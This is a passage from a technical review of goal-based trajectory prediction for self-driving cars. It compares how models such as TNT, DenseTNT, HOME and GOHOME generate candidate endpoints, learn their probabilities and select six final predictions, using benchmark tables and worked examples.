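$$L = 0.1\,L_1 + 1.0\,L_2 + 0.1\,L_3,$$

and one training run of about 50 passes through the data fits all the networks together.

Planners now use a similar arrangement to choose the self-driving car's own path. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) builds on a planner that generates a finite set of trajectories and selects one by its predicted driving quality. *PlanWAM* (2026) trains its scores on a simulator's ratings of each trajectory rather than on distance from the human driver's trajectory. That suits planning, because a good trajectory shouldn't score badly just because the driver chose a different one. TNT's labels are more reasonable for forecasting other drivers, since the aim is to predict what they actually do.

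The last step reduces the 50 trajectories to six. TNT considers them in order of score, from highest to lowest, and keeps a trajectory only if it is far enough from all those already kept. Zhao and colleagues adapted this from non-maximum suppression (NMS), a method from object detection. They measure how close trajectories are with the same distance D as in the labels, so two trajectories that reach the same place by different routes can both be kept. The method is greedy and depends on a fixed distance threshold, which suits some scenes better than others.

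### What each stage contributes

Zhao and colleagues measured the errors after each stage on the Argoverse validation set:

| Stages used | Trajectories or goals kept | minFDE | minADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 50 | 0.533 m | – | 2.7% |
| Goals and paths | 50 | 0.534 m | 0.488 m | 2.7% |
| Goals only | 6 | 1.629 m | – | 21.6% |
| Goals and paths | 6 | 1.632 m | 0.877 m | 21.6% |
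| Goals, paths, scoring and selection | 6 | 1.292 m | 0.728 m | 9.3% |

The 50 goals nearly always include one close to the true endpoint. Adding paths changes minFDE by a few millimetres at most, so the path network ends its paths at the goals it receives, at least for goals near the true endpoint. But minFDE measures only the best trajectory, so this result doesn't show whether the paths to the other goals are sensible.

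Choosing six goals by probability alone raises the miss rate from 2.7% to 21.6%. Some increase is unavoidable with fewer attempts, but it is probably much larger because probability is spread over neighbouring candidates. Suppose a car has a 60% chance of going straight, spread evenly over ten candidates, and a 40% chance of turning right, spread evenly over ten others. Each straight candidate has a probability of 6% and each turning candidate 4%. The six most probable goals are then all straight ahead, and the model misses every right turn.

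Scoring and selection bring the miss rate down to 9.3%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the final stage narrows the predictions to six "without much loss". That seems generous, because minFDE is still more than twice as high as it is for 50 goals, and the miss rate is more than three times as high. A good trajectory is usually among the 50, but TNT often fails to select it.

The final stage also rescores the trajectories and removes near-duplicates, but the table doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Some evidence suggests that removing duplicates accounts for most of the improvement. In their report on the 2021 Waymo challenge, Gu and colleagues tested "vanilla TNT" on the same validation set and got a minFDE of 1.35 m and a miss rate of 9.5%. The method in that report applies NMS to the goals and then generates the paths, without rescoring them. It's not clear whether their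 version of TNT also left out rescoring. If it did, rescoring improved minFDE by only about 0.06 m and the miss rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Waymo did not release TNT's code, and others had difficulty reproducing its results. Liu and colleagues got a minFDE of 2.12 m and a miss rate of 31%, worse than Zhao and colleagues got from the goal stage alone. They report that the paper omits several details, including the distance threshold for removing near-duplicates. When too few trajectories were far enough apart, Liu and colleagues filled the remaining places with all-zero trajectories. In agent-centred coordinates, these mean that a moving car stops immediately, so they are mostly wasted predictions. This may explain part of the gap. Gu and colleagues came much closer to the original figures, but one of them, Hang Zhao, had also worked on TNT and may have known the missing details.

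These are all validation results. On Argoverse's test set, whose futures are not public, TNT had a minFDE of 1.54 m and a miss rate of 13.3%.

### Testing the three premises

TNT's experiments provide some evidence on each premise behind goal-based prediction. The best supported is that a finite set of candidates can cover the possible endpoints. Zhao and colleagues varied the spacing of the candidates along the lanes:

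| Spacing | minFDE, best of 6 | minADE, best of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.55 m | 0.79 m |
| 2 m | 1.31 m | 0.73 m |
| 1 m | 1.29 m | 0.72 m |
| 0.5 m | 1.29 m | 0.72 m |

Spacing candidates less than 1 m apart made no difference. At 1 m spacing, an endpoint on the centreline is at most 0.5 m from a candidate, so most of the remaining 1.29 m of error must come from other sources, mainly the choice of which six trajectories to keep. On Waymo's own dataset of pedestrians near crossings and intersections, also with a 3-second horizon, shrinking the grid cells from 2 m to 1 m cut minFDE from 0.41 m to 0.33 m. Cells of 0.5 m and 0.2 m both gave 0.32 m. Gu and colleagues saw the same levelling off at 1 m in DenseTNT.

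The test of the offsets measures coverage more directly. On average, the best of the 50 goals was 0.53 m from the true endpoint with offsets and 0.69 m without them. The 50 goals without offsets are a subset of the 1,000 candidates, so the average distance from an endpoint to the nearest of all 1,000 is at most 0.69 m. Rare failures, such as cars turning into driveways missing from the map, might barely change this average, but only 2.7% of endpoints were more than 2 m from all 50 shifted goals. In some of those cases, the full set may have included a good candidate that the model did not select.

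To test whether one path per goal is enough, Zhao and colleagues replaced the path network with a CVAE, which can draw several different paths to the same goal. Both networks had a minADE of 0.73 m with one path per goal, and the CVAE's fell to 0.71 m when it drew ten. They take this small improvement as support for their assumption that one path to each goal dominates.

The result supports predicting only one path per goal, but the test is weaker than it looks. TNT measured the error after the final selection, so with ten paths for each of 50 goals, the model still had to cut 500 trajectories to six. This selection could have discarded an unusual but correct path. The CVAE's ten paths to each goal may also have been nearly identical, a common failure in such models. Comparing the best of all 500 paths with the best of the original 50 would have avoided the selection problem.

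The premise that the endpoint carries most of the uncertainty is the least directly tested, since Zhao and colleagues did not report results with the true endpoint as input, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Going from the final six trajectories to the full 50 lowers minFDE by 0.76 m, from 1.29 m to 0.53 m, but lowers minADE by only 0.24 m, from 0.73 m to 0.49 m. If this trend continued in a straight line, a perfect endpoint would still leave an average error of about 0.3 m. The endpoint would then account for a little over half of the average error, much as it did for PECNet's pedestrians. The true share could be higher, because some of the remaining 0.3 m may be noise in Argoverse's recorded futures, which Gao and colleagues note are machine generated.

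### Beyond 3 seconds

All of these tests used a 3-second horizon, so they don't show whether the same design, with 50 goals and one path to each, would work at 8 seconds, the horizon of Waymo's benchmark.

Coverage is probably the easier problem. Suppose a car's average speed is uncertain by 2 m/s either way. Its possible endpoints then span 12 m of lane after 3 seconds and 32 m after 8. With candidates a metre apart, 50 goals cover that range on about four lanes at 3 seconds, but on only one and a half at 8. The car may also have passed a second junction by then, which adds more lanes. Keeping more goals or spacing them further apart would help, and Waymo's looser limits at 8 seconds allow wider spacing.

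Predicting a single path to each endpoint is harder to justify at 8 seconds, and the CVAE test provides no evidence about how often drivers take different paths to the same endpoint over that time.

Gu and colleagues used intermediate goals in their winning entry for the 2021 Waymo challenge, much as Zhao and colleagues had suggested for long horizons. They considered their goal-first method good enough at 3 seconds, but found longer forecasts "still challenging" because the possible endpoints spread widely. Their model therefore predicts goals at 3, 5 and 8 seconds in turn. With N choices at each time, there are N³ combinations. The model keeps the most probable ones and generates a path through each. Two futures with the same final position can then differ in where the car is at 3 or 5 seconds. The report doesn't compare this model with a version that predicts only the 8-second goal, so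 it is unclear how much the intermediate goals helped.

*From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) extends goal-based prediction for pedestrians to horizons of up to a minute. For each goal, its model predicts a distribution over intermediate points and paths instead of a single path.

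## Where candidate destinations come from and how they get probabilities

A goal-based model can only choose well if one of its candidates is close to where the agent actually ends up. TNT's vehicle candidates all lie along lanes, about a metre apart. Later models spread points across the full width of the road, divided the ground into image cells, scored whole pieces of lane, or let a network propose goals for each scene. Each kind of candidate makes some endpoints hard or impossible to represent:

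| Candidates | What they can represent | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Points on centrelines | The lane and the distance along it | Position across the lane, and anywhere away from a lane |
| Dense points across the lanes | Position both along and across the lane | Driveways, car parks and other places missing from the map |
| Cells of an image | Any place inside the image, on or off the road | Anything beyond the image's edge |
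| Lane segments | The lane and the rough distance along it | The exact position within the segment |
| Whole lane paths | The route through a junction | How far the agent will get |
| Goal areas | A neighbourhood and the lanes in it | An exact endpoint |

Most models have some way round these limits. TNT's offsets, for example, can move a goal sideways from the centreline.

### Dense points across the road

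Gu and colleagues designed DenseTNT because they thought sparse candidates described the road too coarsely. A sparse candidate produces only one goal, so a model can't make two different predictions around it. This objection is stronger against models that use one candidate per lane segment than against TNT, whose candidates are a metre apart. Positions on the same stretch of lane also differ in ways that matter, such as distance from the lane boundary.

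DenseTNT fills the lanes within 50 m of the vehicle with candidate destinations 1 m apart. If the map gives only centrelines, the candidates cover a strip extending 3 m to either side of each centreline. A 50 m stretch of lane then has about 300 candidates, compared with 50 along the centreline alone.

DenseTNT first scores the lanes. In training, the lane closest to the true endpoint has the label 1 and all others have 0. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each lane as a separate yes-or-no question. The model then drops the points on unlikely lanes, which saves a lot of computation, but no later step can recover a lane dropped by mistake.

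Next, attention links each remaining point to the map. A small network turns the coordinates of point i into a feature vector, and from this the model computes a query vector q_i. It also computes a key k_j and a value v_j for every lane and agent j in the scene. The point's new features are a weighted average of the values:

$$F_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

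where d is the length of the key vectors. The weight a_ij is large when the query and key match well. A point in a right-turn lane can therefore draw mostly on the features of that lane, while a point 3 m to its left draws on those of the lane beside it. TNT has to score both from a single vector for the agent and the points' coordinates.

Finally, a two-layer network scores each point from its new features, and a softmax over all the points turns the scores into probabilities, as in TNT.

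On the Argoverse validation set, dense scoring cut the miss rate from 9.5% to 8.2% and minFDE from 1.35 m to 1.28 m, with NMS choosing the final six goals in both cases. The set has 39,472 examples, so sampling error could explain only a few tenths of a percentage point of the drop in miss rate. But dense scoring adds points across the lane and gives each point its own map features, and the test doesn't show which of these changes helped.

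Gu and colleagues also varied the spacing while using DenseTNT's optimiser, a search procedure, instead of NMS to choose the goals. The second column below gives the greatest possible distance from an endpoint to its nearest candidate on a square grid.

| Spacing | Greatest distance | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.12 m | 1.42 m | 12.5% |
| 2 m | 1.41 m | 1.34 m | 9.0% |
| 1 m | 0.71 m | 1.27 m | 7.0% |
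| 0.5 m | 0.35 m | 1.27 m | 7.0% |

With candidates spaced 3 m apart on a grid, an endpoint in the middle of four of them is more than 2 m from each, so even the closest one counts as a miss. Closer spacing removes this problem. Reducing the spacing from 1 m to 0.5 m quadruples the number of candidates but does not improve the results, so the remaining errors must come from the probabilities or from how six candidates are chosen.

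### A heatmap over the whole scene

DenseTNT's points still have to lie on mapped lanes. Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2021) argue in *HOME* that this makes it very hard to predict a driver who breaks the traffic rules or slows down to park at the side of the road. Their model instead outputs a heatmap that covers the whole area around the car, including places with no mapped lane.

HOME takes in a top-down picture of 224 × 224 cells, each 0.5 m wide, centred on the car. The picture has 5 layers for the map, 20 for the car's past positions and 20 for those of other agents. A convolutional network reduces it to a 14 × 14 grid with 512 features per cell. Separately, a recurrent network encodes each agent's track, and attention combines the car's track with the others. HOME adds the result to every cell of the 14 × 14 grid.

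The input image reaches only 56 m in each direction, and a car travelling faster than about 67 km/h leaves it within 3 seconds. HOME therefore adds two rings of cells around the small grid, making it 18 × 18, and then enlarges it to 288 × 288 cells of 0.5 m. The resulting heatmap reaches 72 m in each direction, which covers 3 seconds of travel at up to about 86 km/h. The network fills in the outer part from the cells at the edge, since it has no map input there.

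Each cell's output is a value between 0 and 1. The training target is a Gaussian bump that equals 1 at the true endpoint and has a standard deviation of four cells, or 2 m. With Y as the target, Ŷ as the output and P as the number of cells, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} (\hat{Y}_p-Y_p)^2\,\ell_p,$$

where ℓ is log Ŷ in the cell that contains the endpoint and (1 − Y)⁴ log(1 − Ŷ) in every other cell. This is a focal loss, which means that it concentrates on cells where the output is badly wrong. Ordinary cross-entropy would work poorly because only one of the 82,944 cells contains the endpoint. Suppose that cell has an output of 0.1 and all the others have 0.01. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the missed endpoint would add 2.3 to the sum and the other cells about 830 between them, so training would mostly push small values closer to zero. The squared factor reduces the other cells'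 total to about 0.08 and leaves the endpoint's at 1.9.

The factor (1 − Y)⁴ reduces the penalty for near misses. It is about 0.0002 in a cell 1 m from the endpoint, 0.02 at 2 m, and 0.96 at 6 m. DenseTNT's labels, like TNT's, don't distinguish near misses from distant ones.

To test the heatmap, Gilles and colleagues kept the same encoder but replaced the output with six endpoints trained by winner-takes-all. On Argoverse's validation set, the miss rate was 13.0% with the six endpoints and 6.8% with the heatmap. Part of this difference arose because the six-endpoint model compressed the whole picture into one vector. A heatmap model with the same bottleneck is a fairer comparison, and its miss rate was 8.0%. The minFDE hardly changed (1.26 m for the six endpoints and 1.28 m for the heatmap without the bottleneck), partly because HOME chose its six points to minimise misses.

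### Drawing the heatmap only along likely lanes

Most of HOME's cells cover buildings, gardens and roads that the car won't reach. *GOHOME* (Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of the computation spent on these cells by using the map as a graph. It divides the map into lanelets, sections of lane about 10 m long, each linked to the sections before it, after it and on either side. The encoder repeatedly updates each lanelet's features with those of its neighbours and adds information about the agents' motion. The model then scores every lanelet, of which an average scene has 140, and keeps the top 20 or so.

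For each lanelet it keeps, GOHOME draws a strip 20 m long and 4 m wide that bends with the lane. The model predicts one set of features for each position along the strip and one for each position across it, and each cell gets the sum of the two sets for its position. With half-metre cells, this takes 40 + 8 = 48 sets of features instead of 320. GOHOME then turns the features into a value for each cell and copies the strips onto a square grid, averaging the values where strips overlap. It is trained with the same target and focal loss as HOME.

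Twenty strips cover at most 1,600 m², about 4% of the 192 m square that Gilles and colleagues used to test the method's speed. GOHOME needs 0.09 billion arithmetic operations, compared with HOME's 4.8 billion. Replacing the image encoder with the graph reduces the count to 0.81 billion, and the strips account for the rest of the reduction. The miss rate rose slightly, from 6.8% to 7.1%, and minFDE fell from 1.28 m to 1.26 m.

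Discarding lanelets didn't hurt accuracy either. With strips for all lanelets, the model processed 17 frames per second and had a miss rate of 7.5%. Keeping only the top 20 lanelets raised the speed to 34 frames per second and lowered the miss rate to 7.1%. With the top 10, the speed was 45 frames per second and the miss rate was 7.3%.

The saving means that GOHOME cannot predict some endpoints that HOME can. A car that turns into an unmapped car park, more than 2 m from every centreline, ends outside all the strips, although Gilles and colleagues call the output "unconstrained". This barely affects the average on Argoverse, where most endpoints are on lanes.

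Heatmaps are also easy to combine. Averaging two models' sets of six trajectories requires knowing which trajectory in one set matches which in the other, and a bad match gives the same useless average as at the T-junction. Combining two heatmaps only requires averaging their values in each cell. On the Argoverse test set, HOME had a miss rate of 9.8% and GOHOME 10.5%, but averaging their heatmaps gave 9.1%. An ensemble of nine such models reached 8.5%.

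### Lane paths, lane segments and goal areas

Treating a piece of lane as one candidate gives a much shorter list. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes GoalNet, a model from Uber's self-driving group that uses whole paths as candidates. GoalNet finds every lane within 2 m of the vehicle and follows each one forward for 80 m, which is about 6 seconds of driving at 30 mph. Wherever a lane forks, it creates a separate path for each branch. The number of candidates depends on the junction, and a car in a right-turn-only lane might have one or two.

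These paths have no timing, so they don't determine an endpoint. GoalNet predicts one or two trajectories for each path, such as a slow and a fast one, and describes them by distance along the path and distance to the side of it. It also predicts trajectories that follow no path, for drivers who leave the mapped lanes.

On nuScenes, the version with two trajectories per path had an average error of 1.41 m for the best of its three most probable trajectories, compared with 2.40 m for the rebuilt MultiPath and 2.10 m for the best of the other baselines. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gain in sideways error, which was 40–50% lower at long horizons. The candidate paths may not account for all of the improvement, because the model had only about one to choose from for the average vehicle. The version with one trajectory per path output 1.99 trajectories per vehicle on nuScenes, including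 the one that follows no path. Much of the improvement probably came from measuring motion relative to the lane. When Zhang and colleagues removed only that feature, the final error on turns in Uber's own data rose from 5.67 m to 6.64 m.

Deo, Wolff and Beijbom (2022), in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals*, similarly separate route from speed. Their model samples routes through the lane graph to cover different turns, and uses a latent variable for variation in acceleration and braking.

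Lane segments fix the distance as well as the route. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *LTP*, cut lanes into pieces of at most 5 m, score each piece as a possible endpoint and generate one trajectory for each. They compared several lengths on Argoverse before adding any step to remove near-duplicates:

| Length of candidate | minFDE, best of 6 |
|---|---|
| Whole lane | 1.61 m |
| 10 m | 1.30 m |
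| 5 m | 1.23 m |
| 2 m | 1.25 m |

Whole lanes do worst because they leave all the uncertainty about speed to the trajectory prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small rise at 2 m comes from having too many candidates. Without a step to remove near-duplicates, the six best candidates may also be neighbouring pieces of the same lane.

The features of LTP's segments don't depend on which agent the model is predicting, so LTP can compute them once and use them for every vehicle in the scene. Predicting eight agents this way took 12.6 ms, compared with 92.0 ms one at a time. The shared version had a slightly higher minFDE, 1.11 m instead of 1.07 m, because it can't centre the coordinates on each agent.

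*GANet* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) predicts a few rough goals directly from the scene instead of using a list of candidates. The paper argues that hand-designed candidates fail when road users don't behave as the designers assumed, and that a single point carries little information about the road around it. The network takes the highest-confidence goal, collects the features of all lanes within 6 m of it, and uses them to predict six trajectories. These trajectories don't have to end at the goal, which only indicates which part of the map is relevant.

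In GANet, adding one goal area reduced minFDE on Argoverse from 1.076 m to 0.961 m, and using nine gave a similar 0.967 m. If the goals represented different futures, more of them should help, so the gain seems to come mainly from using map information from further ahead. On the test set, GANet's minFDE was 1.161 m, compared with 1.282 m for the DenseTNT version with the lowest minFDE. But GANet's miss rate was 11.8%, compared with 10.3% for the DenseTNT version tuned to reduce misses. The goal area seems to make good predictions more precise without covering more of the possible futures.

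### Candidates that adapt to the scene

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 aims to use fewer candidates by fitting them to each scene. *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025), in its review of earlier methods, calls these candidates adaptive goal points, in contrast to the large fixed sets in TNT and DenseTNT, and warns that the accuracy of methods using them depends largely on the quality of the points.

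*SpecFlow* (2026) learns 20 query vectors and uses each one to retrieve information about the agent and produce one possible endpoint with a confidence. *BEVTraj* (2025) has no HD map to place candidates on, so it builds a top-down view from the car's sensors. It then uses each of a few queries to select a goal from a wider region of possible positions. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) replaces a fixed set of typical endpoints with points generated for the scene, because the fixed ones often fall in places the vehicle can't sensibly go.

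The drawback is that coverage is no longer guaranteed. A 1 m grid has a candidate near every endpoint on the road, whatever the network has learned, but 20 generated points may all miss a rare turn. In training, SpecFlow also matches the true endpoint to the nearest of its 20 points, which brings back the weakness of winner-takes-all training because some points may never be the closest.

Other models use the map to work out where the vehicle could go. *GC-GAT* (2025) proposes goals on the lane graph and uses attention to relate them to the vehicle. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) objects that TNT constrains only a trajectory's last point. Its method extracts the road boundaries in all permitted directions of travel, so that the map can guide the whole path.

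Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, start from 64 typical trajectories and keep the 16 that best fit the lanes the vehicle can reach. To train this selection step, they follow the lane connections from the vehicle's position and measure the distance d_k from the end of each typical trajectory to the nearest reachable lane. The target is

$$P_{\text{lane}}(k) = \frac{\exp(-\alpha d_k)}{\sum_j \exp(-\alpha d_j)},$$

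with α = 1 and distances presumably in metres. A trajectory that ends 3 m from every reachable lane then gets about 5% of the weight of one that ends on a lane.

On Argoverse 2, LAMP scored 0.774 on a measure of whether trajectories follow the road and its rules, compared with 0.665 for MTR, the model by Shi and colleagues on which it builds. Its minFDE was slightly worse, at 1.785 m against 1.667 m. This loss of accuracy probably comes from the typical trajectories themselves rather than the selection step, because removing that step raised minFDE further, to 1.911 m, and lowered the rule-following score to 0.713.

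### Learning probabilities from one endpoint per scene

Each recording shows only one true endpoint, however the model chooses its candidates. If a car turned left, the training labels mark every point on the right-hand road as wrong, even if a right turn was just as likely. A model trained this way can still learn to give both turns a fair probability if other recordings of similar scenes show cars turning right.

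A network can learn probabilities from labels that each record only one outcome, because many scenes look alike and end differently. Suppose the training data has 1,000 scenes that the network can't tell apart, and the car turned left in 700 and right in 300. The network has to give the same probabilities in all of them, and the average cross-entropy loss is smallest when those probabilities are 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. Each label gives probability 1 to the turn the car took, even though the other turn was possible, but the 1,000 labels together have the right frequencies.

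This balance arises from the training updates. For a softmax with cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a candidate's score is its probability minus its label. When the left turn has a probability of 0.7, each left-turn scene contributes 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which raises the left turn's score, and each right-turn scene contributes 0.7, which lowers it. Over the 1,000 scenes, these contributions add up to 700 × (−0.3) + 300 × 0.7 = 0, so the probability stays at 0.7.

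Real scenes are never identical, so the network can learn destination probabilities only if it treats similar scenes alike. A large network could instead memorise how each training scene ended and become overconfident on new ones. Rare outcomes are also hard to learn. If drivers make a U-turn in 1% of scenes of a certain kind and the training data has 200 such scenes, there is a 13% chance that none of them includes a U-turn.

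The predicted probabilities also depend on the loss. HOME's focal loss doesn't train the model to predict the true frequencies, although Gilles and colleagues describe the heatmap as a probability distribution. Suppose the car ends in one cell 10% of the time and in another, far away, 90% of the time. Minimising the expected focal loss gives these cells values of about 0.31 and 0.69, which ranks them correctly but gives the less likely one about three times its true probability.

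This doesn't seem to have hurt HOME much against its competitors. On the Argoverse test set, one score adds −log p to the endpoint error, where p is the probability a model gives the best of its six trajectories. Giving all six the same probability would add log 6 = 1.79, which is what TNT's entry added. HOME's did better, adding 1.58. PRIME, which generates trajectories with a motion planner and ranks them with a learned model, added 1.48.

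Several models also allow more than one candidate to be labelled correct. LTP (Wang et al.) accepts every segment close enough to the endpoint and roughly aligned with the car's heading. GOHOME accepts every lanelet that contains the endpoint, which helps at junctions, where lanes overlap. Because two neighbouring segments can both be correct, the candidates' scores no longer add up to 1, and a planner can't read them directly as the probabilities of separate outcomes.

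GoalNet splits the label equally between all the paths that fit what the car did. If a slow car hasn't reached a fork after 6 seconds, the two branches each get ½. This is reasonable for one scene, but it can distort the probabilities the network learns. Suppose 80% of drivers go straight at a fork, and half the recordings end before the car gets there. If the network can't tell in advance which recordings those are, it learns a probability of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65 for going straight.

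LAMP's lane-based target departs furthest from the recorded data, because it gives weight to plausible endpoints that nobody in the recording reached. It doesn't reflect how often drivers choose those endpoints, so a hard stop and a steady drive straight ahead get the same weight if both end on a reachable lane. LAMP therefore uses this target only to decide which candidates to keep, and trains the final confidences on what drivers did.

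## Choosing six destinations from hundreds

TNT's results showed that the most probable candidates are often neighbours that describe the same manoeuvre, so good probabilities alone don't give a good set of six predictions.

Suppose a model gives a car five possible endpoints along a road and may output only two of them:

| Distance along the road | 20 m | 21 m | 22 m | 24 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
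| Probability | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The car will probably slow down and end up between 20 and 24 m, but there is a 20% chance that it keeps its speed and reaches 40 m. To find the expected error of a pair, take the distance from each endpoint to the nearer of the two predictions and weight it by the endpoint's probability. For the two most probable endpoints, 20 and 21 m, this gives

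$$0.15 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 3 + 0.20 \times 19 = 4.25 \text{ m}.$$

If a hit means within 2 m, this pair also misses the endpoints at 24 and 40 m, which together have a probability of 0.30. Other ways of choosing do much better:

| Method | Endpoints chosen | Expected error | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 20 and 21 m | 4.25 m | 30% |
| NMS with a 2.5 m threshold | 20 and 40 m | 0.95 m | 10% |
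| Widest coverage | 22 and 40 m | 1.05 m | 0% |
| Lowest expected error | 21 and 40 m | 0.75 m | 10% |

A candidate's value depends on which others the model has already chosen. With 20 m as the only prediction, the expected error is 4.95 m. Adding 21 m lowers it to 4.25 m, while adding the less probable 40 m lowers it to 0.95 m. Ranking by probability can't account for this because it scores each candidate alone.

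### Non-maximum suppression

The usual fix is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which Gu and colleagues applied directly to goals in their Waymo entry. With a threshold of 2.5 m, NMS in the example takes the endpoint at 20 m and deletes those at 21 and 22 m. It then takes the one at 40 m, the more probable of the two left.

NMS always keeps the most probable point, even if a neighbour would represent the group better. No threshold would make it choose 21 or 22 m instead of 20 m, so it can't find either of the last two pairs in the table.

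The threshold is also hard to set. With two predictions, anything between 1 and 20 m gives the same pair, but with three it matters:

| Threshold | Endpoints chosen | Expected error | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20, 21 and 40 m | 0.45 m | 10% |
| 1.5 m | 20, 22 and 40 m | 0.45 m | 0% |
| 2.5 m | 20, 24 and 40 m | 0.55 m | 0% |
| 5 m | 20 and 40 m only | 0.95 m | 10% |

With a 5 m threshold, NMS runs out of candidates before it has selected three. In this situation, Liu and colleagues' rebuilt TNT filled the empty places with all-zero trajectories.

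Gu and colleagues object that different heatmaps need different distance thresholds. Neighbouring lanes are often about 3.5 m apart, so a 5 m threshold can delete the predicted endpoint of a lane change. But with a 2.5 m threshold, if the car's speed is uncertain enough to spread its possible endpoints over 30 m of one lane, all six predictions can fit in that lane, and there may be none left for a turn.

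One option is to tie the threshold to the benchmark. *Kraken* (2023) bases its threshold on the scale of Waymo's hit windows and, for each type of agent, uses whichever of three versions of the rule gives the best mAP on the validation set. It reports a strong gain in mAP from NMS, which is expected because mAP penalises duplicates.

### Covering as much probability as possible

HOME, the heatmap model by Gilles and colleagues, chooses its predictions to minimise misses. If the circles of radius 2 m around the K predictions c don't overlap, the expected miss rate is

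$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \int_{\lVert x-c_k\rVert<2} p(x)\,dx,$$

where p is the heatmap, treated as a probability distribution. The best set is therefore the one whose circles contain the most probability.

HOME chooses destinations greedily. For each point, it adds up the probability within the radius. It picks the point with the largest total, sets the heatmap to zero inside that circle, and repeats. In the example, the totals are 0.70 at 20 and 21 m, 0.80 at 22 m, 0.25 at 24 m and 0.20 at 40 m. HOME picks 22 m first and then 40 m, which together cover all the probability.

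The method first doubles the heatmap's resolution to cells of 0.25 m. Gilles and colleagues found that a radius of 1.8 m worked better than the benchmark's 2 m, probably because a smaller circle leaves some margin for errors in the heatmap. In the example, a 2 m circle centred at 22 m only just reaches 20 and 24 m, so with a radius of 1.8 m the method would choose 21 m instead.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. If the endpoints are at 0, 3, 5 and 8 m, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the best first circle covers the middle two. The second can then cover only one of the others, for a total probability of 0.8. Circles centred at 1.5 and 6.5 m would have covered all four. For this kind of problem, though, greedy selection always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the probability that the best set covers.

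*The WayHome* (Scheerer, Michalke and Mathes, 2023) adapts HOME's method to Waymo's rectangular hit windows by summing probability over rectangles instead of circles, with the rectangles based on Waymo's limits. The true window is aligned with the agent's future heading, which the model doesn't know, so the rectangles fit less well on turns. The model produces a separate heatmap for each time and picks six positions from each without linking them into trajectories. This suits the miss rate, which is calculated separately for each time, but the six positions at 3 seconds need not belong to the same futures as the six at 8 seconds.

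### Moving the predictions to reduce distance

Coverage ignores how far a hit is from the true endpoint. An error of 1.9 m counts the same as an error of zero. HOME therefore has a second method, which starts from the coverage result and moves each prediction towards nearby probability, much as k-means clustering does. One update is

$$c_k \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i w_{ik}\,x_i}{\sum_i w_{ik}}, \qquad w_{ik} = \frac{p_i}{d_{ik}}\cdot\frac{m_i}{d_{ik}},$$

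where the sums run over the heatmap cells within 3 m of prediction k. Cell i has position x and probability p, d is its distance from prediction k, and m is its distance from whichever prediction is nearest.

Ordinary k-means moves each centre to the weighted mean of its cells, which minimises squared distance. Dividing a cell's probability p by its distance d from prediction k makes the update minimise unsquared distance instead, which is what minFDE measures, so outlying cells have less influence. The factor m/d, where m is the cell's distance from the nearest prediction, equals 1 when prediction k is the nearest and shrinks to zero as the cell approaches another prediction, because that prediction would already cover the cell.

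In the example, the update starts from the pair with the widest coverage, 22 and 40 m. The cell at 22 m is at distance zero from the first prediction, where the formula would divide by zero, so the update skips that cell. The other cells within 3 m are at 20, 21 and 24 m, with weights of 0.30/2 = 0.15, 0.25/1 = 0.25 and 0.10/2 = 0.05. Their weighted average is 21 m, so the first prediction moves there. The prediction at 40 m has no other cells within 3 m, so it does not move. After this one update, the pair is 21 and 40 m, which has the lowest expected error of any pair.

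The same trade-off appears on real data. On the Argoverse test set, coverage alone gave a miss rate of 10.2% and a minFDE of 1.45 m. Four updates raised the miss rate to 11.3% and lowered minFDE to 1.36 m. Gilles and colleagues ran up to seven updates without retraining, and each one lowered minFDE and raised the miss rate. (The lower miss rate of 9.8% for HOME comes from the later GOHOME paper.)

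They also compared their methods with simpler ones on the validation set:

| Method | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| NMS with a 1.8 m radius | 1.21 m | 10.7% |
| k-means | 1.23 m | 9.3% |
| Greedy coverage | 1.28 m | 6.8% |
| Greedy coverage, then six updates | 1.16 m | 7.4% |

NMS does worse than the last method on both scores, so favoring one score over the other doesn't fully explain its weakness. Well over half of HOME's improvement over direct regression came from the way it picks its six points. The same encoder with six regressed endpoints missed 13.0% of cases. Using the heatmap with NMS would have lowered that only to 10.7%, while HOME's selection method lowered it to 6.8%.

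### DenseTNT's search and the network that imitates it

Gu and colleagues replaced such rules with a direct search for the set y of K goals that has the lowest expected error,

$$f(y) = \sum_{i} h(c_i)\, d(y, c_i),$$

where h is the probability of candidate c. To optimise minFDE, d is the distance from the candidate to the nearest goal in the set. To optimise the miss rate, d is 1 if every goal is more than 2 m away and 0 otherwise.

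The search uses hill climbing. It starts with K random candidates, shifts each one at random, and keeps the new set if the expected error is lower. It also accepts a random 1% of changes whatever their effect, and stops when its time runs out. In the example, goals at 20 and 21 m give an expected error of 4.25 m. Moving the second goal to 24 m lowers the error to 3.75 m, and every further step towards 40 m lowers it again, until it reaches 0.95 m. Moving the first goal to 21 m then gives the best value, 0.75 m.

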